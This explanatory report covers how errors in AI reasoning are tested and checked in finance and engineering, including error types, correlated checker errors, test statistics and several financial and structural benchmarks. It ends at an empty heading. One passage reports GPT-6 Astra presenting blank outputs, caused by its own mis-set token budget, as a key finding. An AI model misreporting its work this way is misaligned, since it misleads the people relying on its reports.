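# Checking AI reasoning in finance and engineering: testing, audit and accountability

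## What can go wrong in a model's reasoning, and how it can be checked

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The steps it writes are called its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Many reasoning models now work as agents, which take actions such as running code or sending a payment, as well as producing text. People in finance and engineering use reasoning models to draft credit analyses, value assets, size beams and write safety-related software. Fluent reasoning can still start from a wrong number or use the wrong formula, so banks, engineering firms and their regulators need ways to find such mistakes, and rules about who is accountable for any they miss.

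Developers sell these systems for broad use. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can analyse scientific data, do online research, and install and test software. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) covering the fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, including finance, quantitative trading, chip design and hardware design.

How well models score on such work depends heavily on who marks it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led SemiAnalysis's 206-task benchmark, GDPx, in late November 2026 with 19.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The tasks are very hard, and safety filters that block some requests lower both scores. The top score was 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November. Epoch AI, a research group, instead gave models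 its own office work and marked them as it would mark staff. In October the leading models met 65% of the marking criteria, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, counted as "still a failed task" because a manager would have sent back every piece. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for its employees. The October models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgment.

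### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder then typically draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The model computes each new token's probabilities from the text so far, so an early difference between runs can spread and, in an agent, may lead to a different search query or line of code. Outputs can also vary because of changes outside the model, such as when a database changes between runs or the operator installs a new version, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this variation.

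Users can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, but the output may still vary. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order depends on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens have almost the same score, a change in the last digits can change which one the decoder takes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" beat "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and "have" beat "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers differed from that word on.

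Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. In tasks typical of finance, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports perfect consistency at temperature zero for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only 12.5% for a 120-billion-parameter model. A consistent model isn't necessarily reliable, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. Reliability is the share of runs, on a stated kind of task, in which the output is correct.

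### Four kinds of error

Take a business that will bring in 10 million in cash next year, with the cash flow growing by 3% a year for ever. The investor discounts future cash at 8% a year, so that 108 due in a year is worth 100 today. Adding up all the future years gives

10/1.08 + (10 × 1.03)/1.08² + (10 × 1.03²)/1.08³ + … = 10/(0.08 − 0.03) = 200 million.

Now suppose the model misreads the growth rate as 5%. The calculation becomes 10/(0.08 − 0.05), or 333 million. The formula and the division are correct, but the result overstates the value of the business by two-thirds. This is a premise error, a wrong input or assumption from which the later steps may follow correctly.

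The method can be wrong even when the inputs are accurate. If the business is a toll road whose concession ends after ten years, the formula for endless growth does not apply, and ten years of the same cash flows are worth about 75 million. Wrong execution is a slip in applying the right method to the right inputs, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 200 million into 20 million. Finally, an answer can break an applicable rule. If the lender's policy caps assumed long-run growth at 2%, the highest value it allows is 10/(0.08 − 0.02), or about 167 million. A report of 200 million breaches that policy even if 3% is the better forecast.

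Arithmetic is the easiest of these to check and, in the evidence so far, among the least common causes of failure. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to construct financial indicators from scratch, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets over three years. The models had to find the formula, fetch the figures from the web and do the calculation. The best system got about 40% of final answers right. The team then examined 300 failures and found that the first error was in the data in 87.7% of them (a wrong figure, a missing field, the wrong period or the wrong unit), in the formula in 8.6% and in the calculation in under 3%. When the team supplied the data, accuracy on company-accounts and macroeconomic indicators generally rose above 80%. The 40% is probably out of date, because stronger models have since overtaken those tested, such as Claude Sonnet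 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the pattern of errors may last longer.

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) found a different mix of errors when it sorted 50 wrong answers to credit-card questions by type. Thirty-five applied the wrong formula or contractual rule, and seven were numerical slips. The models had often found the right passage of the card agreement but ignored an "if" or "only when" that decided whether the clause applied. The most common error therefore seems to depend on the task. Models tend to retrieve the wrong figures when they have to search for them, and to misapply a document's contents when they already have the document.

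Stronger models make premise errors too. During the Epoch trials, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent stores its early results and builds on them, so an early error can lead to work that *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". A reader who looks only for contradictions will miss the error.

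### Verification, validation and independence

Verification checks that an output meets its specification, while validation checks that a system is fit for its use. A program that computes 10/(0.08 − 0.03) and returns 200 passes verification against the formula. It fails validation if the firm intends to use it to value ten-year concessions, because the formula assumes that payments continue forever. Further testing against the same formula will not reveal this problem.

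For either purpose, the check should be independent, meaning that it is unlikely to share the errors of the work it checks. A common-cause error is one that the work and its check share because both depend on the same source. For example, two analysts who take the 5% growth rate from the same faulty data feed will agree on 333 million, but their agreement is no evidence that the rate is correct.

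Probability theory shows how much this matters. Let one reviewer wrongly accept 10% of false claims and another 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same false claim 0.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.05). If the better reviewer's mistakes all fall among those of the other, both miss it 5% of the time, ten times as often with no change in either one's accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this example and give the formula for the cases between. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the rate of shared misses is

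p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The measured correlation between different models' text answers was about 0.25. With that correlation and the rates above, the formula gives roughly 2.1%, four times the figure for independent reviewers.

Buying the second model from another supplier gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 open-weight models, using verdicts read from the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors. However, the share of false claims that both models missed fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading those states, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models' accuracy mattered more than their family. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found much the same on a larger scale. On one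 leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a better model is not necessarily a better cross-check. Warning the reviewing model does not reliably help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models told to watch for another automated grader's known weak spots still repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

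### Ways to check

Recomputing the answer, by hand or in separate code, is quick and catches execution errors. It catches a premise error only if the checker goes back to the source for each input. This takes longer, but the figures above suggest that checkers should spend their time on it.

Running the same task several times exposes unreliability that one run can hide. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that required working through software interfaces. The models looked nearly interchangeable when one success in five attempts counted as a pass, with scores between 85% and 92%. When all five attempts had to succeed, scores ranged from 42% to 86%. A firm whose agent moves money needs the stricter measure, because any failed attempt could send a wrong payment. Repeating a task with different wording or conditions tests robustness,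 which is how far reliability holds under such changes. One useful version of this test needs no answer key. The tester asks separately whether A is larger than B and whether A is smaller than B, and a model that says yes to both has made a mistake. But a model that gets both answers backwards passes the test, as Gorbett and colleagues point out.

A reviewer can also read the steps. In the valuation, a reviewer who sees "growth 5%" can ask where the figure came from, and someone who knows the toll road can object to the formula. This works to the extent that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the answer, which can't be assumed. If a second reviewer checks the work, a model may share the first model's errors, and a person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

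The remaining option is to limit what the system may do. For example, an agent can be allowed to prepare a payment but not to send it, or valuations above a set amount can require a signature. These limits don't make the system's answers more accurate, but they reduce the damage a wrong answer can do.

### What a clean test record proves, and how errors add up

Suppose a system passes n tests without a failure. How high could its true failure rate p still be? The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

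(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, where p is the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. Three hundred such tests therefore support a failure rate below about 1%, and a claim of one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Twenty successful demonstrations are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%, which is slightly too high because n is so small).

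The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the cases the system will meet in use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the testers recognise a failure when they see one. Firms can easily break the first assumption without noticing, for example by counting 300 rewordings of one valuation as 300 tests when they are much closer to one. Wan and colleagues had 55 runs per model on their longest tasks, but these came from only eleven simulated environments. They calculated that treating the runs as independent would have made their margins of error about half as wide as they should be. A new version of the model breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate, so strictly the count of tests starts again.

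If a model gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that it gets 50 steps all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A small improvement in accuracy per step lets it finish much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the length of task a model can finish at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, that length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

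This calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally accurate, that earlier mistakes are never corrected, and that the task needs every step to be right. Actual agents' results differ from its predictions, sometimes by a lot. In the trials by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the long tasks did not score every intermediate step. Part is probably real, because a model that gets the start of a job right tends to get the rest right, so its failures cluster in fewer jobs. Clustered errors therefore leave more long jobs free of error than 0.99⁵⁰ implies, although clustered tests make a clean record weaker evidence than 3/n implies.

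A long run can also fail more often than multiplying the success rates of its steps would suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which planting wrong results in a model's earlier work lowered its later accuracy, and a study of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents rarely caught their own mistakes. In the paper's mathematical model, whether a long run succeeds depends mainly on how often errors are detected and corrected. For example, if each of 50 steps has a 1% error rate, multiplying the success rates gives about a 60% chance of a clean result. A check after each step that caught and repaired four in five errors, and introduced none of its own, would cut the error rate per step to 0.2% and raise that chance to about 90%. The check would have to be independent, however, and a model's review of its own work seldom is.

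## Financial calculations: a benchmark and two automatic checkers

Many financial tasks end in a number that follows from a written formula and documents on file, so they should be among the easier kinds of reasoning to check automatically. Three papers from November 2026 test how well this works. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models get risk calculations right. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) introduces a system that decides whether a question has a valid numerical answer before calculating one. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that checks figures an agent has already reported.

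### How RiskReason builds a task

In risk management, the result of one calculation often determines which amounts or rules apply to the next. Suppose a bank has $50 million of assets it could sell quickly and expects $45 million to flow out in a crisis. Its liquidity ratio is 50/45, or 111%. If a downgrade disqualifies $8 million of those assets, the ratio falls to 42/45, or 93%. A model that misses the downgrade makes a premise error and still reports 111%.

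Yousefi and colleagues wrote 205 tasks of this sort by hand, using invented amounts and contracts. Each task has a reference answer listing every number, classification or decision that a correct response must contain, and a formal specification of the inputs, formulas, conditions, limits and outputs. Annotations record the area of finance and the kind of reasoning involved, such as applying a conditional rule or tracking a balance over time. A map of dependencies shows which values feed into which others, so researchers can trace how far an early mistake spreads. The models see only the wording of the task. Some tasks deliberately give too little information for a single answer, and the correct response to these is a range or a statement of what is missing.

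The 175 standard tasks test one financial mechanism or a simple combination. The 30 long-horizon tasks join several mechanisms, so that the outcome of one step changes the amounts or rules in the next. In one of them, a bank has pledged $60 million of bonds as collateral for a $48 million loan, and interest rates rise by 1.2 percentage points. The bonds have a duration (a measure of how strongly their price reacts to interest rates) of 5.2, so they lose about

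60 × 5.2 × 0.012 = $3.744 million

and are now worth $56.256 million. The lender requires collateral worth 125% of the loan, which is $60 million, so the bank must pay in the missing $3.744 million. This payment reduces its cash from $4 million to $0.256 million, below its required minimum of $1.5 million. The bank borrows $1.244 million to make up the difference. Its total debt is now $80.744 million, or 4.04 times its equity of $20 million, and the limit is 4. By fixing its cash shortage, the bank has breached its debt limit. Each step is simple, but a model that stops once the cash is back at the minimum will miss the breach.

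The team gave each of eleven models one attempt at each task. A response passed only if every required part matched the reference answer.

| Model | Standard tasks | Long-horizon tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89.7% | 28 of 30 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 27 of 30 | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.4% | 26 of 30 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.3% | 27 of 30 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.3% | 26 of 30 | 82.9% |
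| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.7% | 21 of 30 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 46.9% | 10 of 30 | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 49.7% | 5 of 30 | 44.9% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 33.1% | 1 of 30 | 28.8% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 8.0% | 0 of 30 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.4% | 0 of 30 | 6.3% |

### Where the long tasks fail

The long tasks were much harder than the standard ones for the small open models in the lower half of the table, which date from 2025, but not for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better on the long tasks. If errors simply multiplied from step to step, the long tasks should have been much harder for every model. But the two sets differ in content, and a single long task changes a model's score by more than three percentage points, so the scores don't prove that length makes no difference.

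The number of required outputs seems to matter more than the length of the chain. On standard tasks, the eleven models together passed 64.9% of attempts when the dependency map had one to three outputs, and 47.1% when it had ten or more. The length of the longest path through the map had no clear effect. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a response with more fields has more chances to get one wrong.

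The most serious errors the team describes in long tasks come from the weaker models. In one task, Phi-4 had to record a $12 million repayment of principal but added it to the senior debt instead of subtracting it, which distorted the interest payments. In another, it proposed asset sales to bring a bank's capital back to the required 6% of risk-weighted assets, but the sales would have left the ratio at about 5.6%. In a third, DianJin got 24 of 25 figures right but gave the amount available to pay out as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million. Its answer would have scored 96% on the share of correct figures, although it would have allowed a payment of six times the amount available.

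Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed two long tasks because of how it reported its results. Its main figures were correct, but it left out or reworded some descriptions in one task and wrote signs and percentages in a different form in the other. Elsewhere in the benchmark, strong models made wrong decisions that a check of their calculations alone would have missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly calculated a borrower's probability of default under stress as 23.62%, then compared the unstressed figure of 13.39% with the 15% limit and reported no breach. GPT-6 Sol and Luna calculated that a bank's core capital was falling, yet accepted a claim that it was growing stronger.

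Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Yousefi and colleagues list at least eight standard tasks whose reference answer needs rechecking or depends on a convention the task does not specify, such as which of two definitions of leverage to use. Eight tasks are about 4% of the benchmark, twice the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the ranking at the top means little. The gap between the top six models and the rest is far too large for doubtful references to explain.

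### VerifiQuant: deciding whether to calculate

A benchmark score doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. A common way to prevent arithmetic errors is to have the model write a short program and then run it. But the program can run without an error message even when the model has guessed a missing input or picked the wrong formula. Ko and colleagues therefore limit the model to choosing a formula from a library and filling in the inputs, while prewritten code does the calculation.

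The library holds 250 "contracts", which are specifications for formulas rather than legal agreements. Each contract states when its formula applies, which inputs it needs and which conventions a question might leave open. It also includes code for the calculation and checks on the input values. For example, the loan contract needs a principal, an annual interest rate and a term in years. It rejects any rate of 1.0 or above, which catches a user who enters 6% as "6" instead of "0.06".

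VerifiQuant then handles each question in five steps:

1. A keyword search finds the four contracts that best match the question, and the language model picks one. If none supports the requested calculation, the system refuses. If the user has given only a vague goal, such as finding out whether a project is worthwhile, it asks which measure the user wants.
2. The language model copies values from the question into the contract's inputs. Ordinary code looks for gaps, and the system asks the user for anything missing.
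3. Code runs the contract's checks on the values. If one fails, the system stops and names the check.
4. The language model judges whether the question leaves open any convention on the contract's list, such as whether payments fall at the start or end of each year. If the choice would change the calculation, the system asks the user. If it affects only how to read the result, the system continues with a warning.
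5. The contract's code calculates the answer. The system saves a record of the contract and its version, the inputs, and the checks they passed.

To test the refusals, Ko and colleagues made 80 trap questions that should not get a plain numerical answer. They removed an input, entered an impossible value, left a convention unspecified or asked for something out of scope, with 20 questions of each kind. In one trap, they changed a share's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left the closing price at $165, so that the share appeared to gain 6,500% in a week. A baseline system that writes its own program, with the same four contracts' code for reference, reported the 6,500% gain. So did a second baseline with written instructions to look for all these problems. VerifiQuant stopped because the contract checks for price changes above 200%.

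The table compares the systems on the traps and on 250 valid questions. In the third row, the model reads the same contract specifications one step at a time, but evaluates the checks itself and writes its own program.

| System | Traps given a number | Valid questions: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-writing baseline | 48.8% | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Baseline with instructions | 27.5% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
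| Specifications read in steps | 8.8% | 73.6% | 1.2% | 25.2% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 81.2% | 2.8% | 16.0% |

VerifiQuant failed on far fewer traps than either baseline. Most of its advantage over the baseline with instructions came from traps that left a convention open, where that baseline gave a number 80% of the time and VerifiQuant 22%. When an input was missing or the request was out of scope, the instructions alone were enough. The third row suggests that asking one question at a time against a written specification is what prevents these failures. Running the contract's code made no measurable difference on the traps, but it let VerifiQuant answer more valid questions, because the programs the model wrote often failed to run.

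However, VerifiQuant gave no answer to 16% of the valid questions, and it gave more wrong answers to them than the baseline with instructions. Ko and colleagues also rebuilt the library with only 50 formulas and asked 199 questions that needed a formula outside it. VerifiQuant declined 88.9% of them and got 4.0% wrong. The program-writing baseline got 95.0% right and 4.5% wrong, so nearly all of VerifiQuant's refusals prevented a correct answer.

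All these results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly weak model by late 2026. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, VerifiQuant's lead over the baseline with instructions on the traps shrank from 17.1 to 11.7 percentage points, because the baseline improved and VerifiQuant did not. The lead might be even smaller with current models.

### FinVerify: checking an agent's figures

FinVerify starts from a finished answer. To decide what to check, Guan and colleagues had a language model sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest error. In 145 cases, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the figure. Another 32 answers used the wrong definition, method or interpretation, eight compared figures that were not comparable, and three used the wrong period. The earliest error was in arithmetic or accounting in only two cases. No person checked this sorting, but data errors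 were also the most common kind in the financial indicators that Yang and colleagues studied.

Each category became a check. The source check tests whether every number appears in the evidence and, where possible, compares it with the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies tag figures in these filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which records what each figure measures, for which period and in which unit. The comparability check tests whether the numbers in a calculation match in these respects. The accounting check reruns the calculation and checks the result against any formula the company has filed, such as the list of items that add up to its total assets. The definition check tests whether the agent used the right formula for the measure. FinVerify uses the formula in the question if there is one, and otherwise uses a registry of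 standard definitions. If the question has a cut-off date, the timing check fails any answer that relies on a later document.

Before these checks run, a language model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's steps. It lists each number with an exact quotation to support it, and code discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence. Fixed rules then select the relevant checks. FinVerify accepts an answer only if all of them pass and rejects it if any proves a violation. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to a person.

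If FinVerify has an independent formula f, it computes the expected value v̂ = f(x₁, …, xₙ) from the inputs and compares it with the reported value v. The answer fails if |v̂ − v| is larger than a small tolerance. One answer gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for 2025, in millions of dollars, as

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946.

All four items were in the filing and the addition was correct, so the answer passed both the source check and the rerun of the calculation. But the company's list includes a fifth item, inventory, worth 4,804. The correct total is 13,750, and FinVerify rejected the answer.

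Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers. The first contains multi-step analyses by financial agents. XBRLFiling contains requests for totals in company accounts, and FinanceBench contains broader questions about company filings. For FinQA and TAT-QA, the only evidence is a short text and a table. The figures below exclude responses that contained no number.

| Test set | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
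|---|---|---|
| Agent analyses | 135 of 190 (71%) | 65 of 167 (39%) |
| XBRLFiling | 94 of 96 (98%) | 17 of 501 (3%) |
| FinanceBench | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| FinQA | 25 of 93 (27%) | 46 of 483 (10%) |
| TAT-QA | 4 of 54 (7%) | 13 of 541 (2%) |

FinVerify works very well when a company's filed figures and formulas are enough to determine the answer, but it misses most errors when it has only a text and a table. The agent analyses are the closest to an analyst's real work. On these, FinVerify rejected 71% of the 190 wrong answers, accepted 21 and abstained on 34, but it also rejected two in five correct answers. The 71% may overstate how well it would do on new errors, because the team designed the checks around the same 190. A language model that simply judged the same analyses rejected 36% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, though it did not have the company filings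 that FinVerify consulted.

Current models still make the mistakes that these checks target. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held. The model answered 256, a figure that appeared in a filing but covered only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Looking up 256 in the filing would not reveal the error. Of the failed figures from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 68% to 82% were errors of this kind, in which the agent copied or calculated correctly but the result did not answer the question.

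### Testing the checkers on a loan condition

A company has earnings of 120 million and interest payments of 45 million, and its lender requires earnings to be at least 2.5 times interest. An agent calculates 120/45 = 2.67 and reports that the company meets the condition. But interest under the loan agreement also includes interest on leases, and the company paid another 5 million of that. The correct figure is 120/(45 + 5) = 2.4, so the company is in breach.

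The agent's inputs and division are correct, but it used the wrong definition of interest. Judging by its published design, FinVerify could catch this error if the user's question included the loan agreement's definition. FinVerify would then check the agent's calculation for lease interest, find only the 45, and reject the answer.

If the question asked only for the company's interest cover, FinVerify would fall back on the standard formula in its registry, which divides earnings by interest expense. It would apply this formula to the agent's own 120 and 45, and the answer would probably pass. Adding the loan agreement to the evidence might not help, because FinVerify takes its formulas from the question, the company's filed calculations and the registry. The Texas Instruments answer also left out one component, but the company had filed a machine-readable list of what the total should include,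 and a private loan agreement doesn't come with such a list.

VerifiQuant does its own calculation, so it would not check the agent's 2.67. With a textbook contract for interest cover, it would take 120 and 45 from the question, flag nothing as missing or implausible, and also return 2.67. It would return 2.4 only if someone wrote a contract for this loan agreement with lease interest as a required input. VerifiQuant would then request the lease figure if the question left it out. A more general contract could list the treatment of lease interest as an open convention, and the system should then stop and request clarification.

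FinVerify is therefore more likely than VerifiQuant to catch the error without special preparation, but it depends on the user knowing that the agreement has its own definition and including that definition in the question. VerifiQuant needs more work in advance, but could then protect users who have never read the agreement.

### Who checks the specification?

The main objection to both systems, as the loan example illustrates, is that a check is only as good as its specification. If the same model wrote the specification and the answer, both may be wrong for the same reason.

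VerifiQuant is open to this objection. A language model wrote all 250 contracts. According to the paper's appendix, it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also later chooses between the contracts and fills in their inputs. Ko and colleagues reply that the model did not have to invent the formulas, because it worked from reference code supplied with the benchmark. Automatic tests then confirmed that each contract's code ran and its rules were well formed, and people can review the contracts before use. But Ko and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies a contract while the system is running. Their tests caught three contracts that returned a series of numbers instead of one, but missed another that treats a necessary input, the number of units, as optional and sets it to zero by default.

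The model also had a sample question and its worked solution when it wrote each contract, and the 250 valid test questions were these same sample questions. In 86 contracts it repeated a number from the question. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would write a contract for an unfamiliar loan agreement.

Guan and colleagues take the formula from a source that the answering model does not control, such as the question, the company's filing or the registry. The language model can't add or remove any of the 20 functions that do the checking. This approach is stronger because it removes one way for the check to repeat the agent's mistake. The language model still decides which measure the question is about, and which period and unit belong to each number. In four of the five test sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 both made these decisions and wrote the answers. The team did not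 measure how often a wrong period or unit assigned by the model led to a wrong check result.

Such errors have occurred in the checker described in *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), on which FinVerify's source and accounting checks build. That checker accepted no answer known to be wrong in 18 combinations of model and test set, but it rejected some correct answers, sometimes because it had set up the wrong problem. In one case it compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026, and in another it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and made an unnecessary adjustment for depreciation.

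*NumTrace* gives some idea of how large the effect can be. When Zhu and colleagues first scored Claude Opus 5.5, only 70.8% of its figures appeared to refer to the right company, item, period and unit. After the team fixed 18 kinds of mistake in its scoring program, the same answers scored 93.8%, so most of the apparent errors had come from the program.

The team also asked a second programmer to write the reference calculations from the written rules. The two versions agreed on 443 of 444 values. As Zhu and colleagues point out, this confirms that the code follows the rules but not that the rules are right, and 194 of the 216 rules were the team's own choices. A financial analyst who reviewed 853 reference entries found problems in 33. For the loan condition, the equivalent check is to have someone read the agreement's definition of interest before any calculation starts.

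### Why live results could differ

Constructed tasks make answers possible to score, but they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Every *RiskReason* task is self-contained, so the models did not have to find a missing contract, choose between two versions of the accounts or notice that a regulation had changed. No human experts took the test, so we can't tell whether a model that scores 90% is better or worse than the analyst it might replace.

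The trap questions for VerifiQuant favour it in a different way. Ko and colleagues made most of them by breaking a rule in one of the system's own contracts, so a relevant check usually existed. They also collected 80 queries written without reference to the contracts and asked five people with finance training to judge the right response to each. The panel decided that 46 of them should not get a plain number. VerifiQuant gave a number for four of those and the baseline with instructions did so for six, but this difference could easily be chance. VerifiQuant answered only seven of the 34 queries that should have been answered, mostly because it lacked the formula or failed to find it. It withheld numbers on this set mainly because its library was limited, and there was no sign that it detected missing information better than the baseline did.

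The value of an alarm also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. In FinVerify's test on agent analyses, 53% were wrong. Suppose that only 10% are wrong in live use and that the checker's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 71 of the 100 wrong ones and 350 of the 900 correct ones, so only about one rejection in six would be justified. About 95% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 90% before the check, but reviewers would have to clear the 350 correct answers that were rejected. A checker built by Hall and colleagues produced a similar pattern on the 600 XBRLFiling questions. It rejected 37 correct answers from GPT-5.5 and at most three wrong ones, because GPT-5.5 made very few mistakes.

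Rounding the figures in a document can change how many errors a language model finds. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested language models on 43 sets of company accounts without errors and 62 with one planted error each. In nine of the 14 completed runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the error-free accounts. In one run, the model had no false alarms and found every planted error when the accounts showed unrounded figures. When the figures were rounded, as they are in most published accounts, the same model found 79% of the planted errors.

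*AUDITFLOW* (2026) describes a system that searches company filings for breaches of reporting rules. On 1,000 known violations, the system's fixed rules alone got 86.7% right, and adding a language-model agent raised this only to 87.7%. The test included no filings that complied with the reporting rules, so it doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides the closest thing to evidence from live use. Its checker splits an answer into separate claims and recalculates derived figures with 47 formula templates. For four weeks, 24 analysts at a financial firm used it on 1,847 queries about company filings. The team reports a false-positive rate of 6.1% and a false-negative rate of 3.8%, but there was no comparison group, and they treat the numbers as guidance for design rather than precise estimates. The false-negative rate counts only the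 27 missed errors that analysts noticed, so it excludes any that got past both the checker and the analysts.

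## Structural calculations: repeated runs and layered checks

Engineers analyse beams and frames using established formulas and tested software. The software needs a description of the structure, including where the supports are and which loads act on it. Language models can now write that description from a plain-language request. If a model puts a support in the wrong place, the software's results will be correct for the structure described but not for the one the engineer intended.

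### One beam, 500 times

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, gave a model the same beam problem 500 times to measure how often it answered correctly. They wrote eight problems about beams 10 m long. Four beams were supported at both ends. The other four were supported at the left end and the middle, leaving the right half unsupported. In each group, one beam carried a single load of 10 kN (roughly the weight of one tonne), and one carried 10 kN per metre spread over one metre. The other two carried the single load plus a spread load, which covered one metre on one beam and the full length on the other. The model had to give the size and direction of the force at each support.

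Reliability was the number of correct runs divided by 500. To test robustness, the team moved the load along the beam in steps of 1 m and ran each new position another 500 times. They summarised the results as

robustness = 1 / (1 + σ/R),

where R is the average reliability across the positions and σ is its standard deviation. If reliability averages 80% and varies by 20 percentage points, robustness is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The formula measures only how even the results are. A model that was right 10% of the time at every position would get a perfect score of 1, so the number means little without the average beside it.

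The model, Llama-3.3 70B, did best on beams with a support at each end. Its average reliability was 87.1% with the single load and 93.6% with the short spread load, but about 75% when two loads acted together. It did much worse when a load sat directly over a support. That support carries the whole load, so this should be the easiest case, but in one such run the model split the load equally between the two supports. Other wrong answers had an algebra error or gave the right force in the wrong direction.

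Reliability also fell sharply when the load was on the overhanging half, and dropped below 10% in one of the combined cases. A load there tips the beam about the middle support. With 10 kN placed 9 m from the left end, the middle support must push up with 10 × 9/5 = 18 kN, and the left support must hold the beam down with 8 kN.

Liu and colleagues then had the same model write a program for OpenSees, an open-source structural analysis package that did the calculation. Reliability rose above 99% on all eight problems. The remaining errors were in the description of the beam. The model sometimes added a support under the free end, or applied a load to the first two metres when it should have covered only the second. The software cannot detect premise errors like these, where the input itself is wrong.

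This result depended heavily on the prompt, which included a complete worked example and short demonstrations of the commands that models tended to misuse. On three further beams, the agent scored 100%, 99.8% and 99.6% with the full prompt. It scored zero on all three without the worked example, and between 2.6% and 62.3% without the demonstrations. The 99% therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt and software, and a firm that changes any of them needs to test again.

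### Newer models and larger structures

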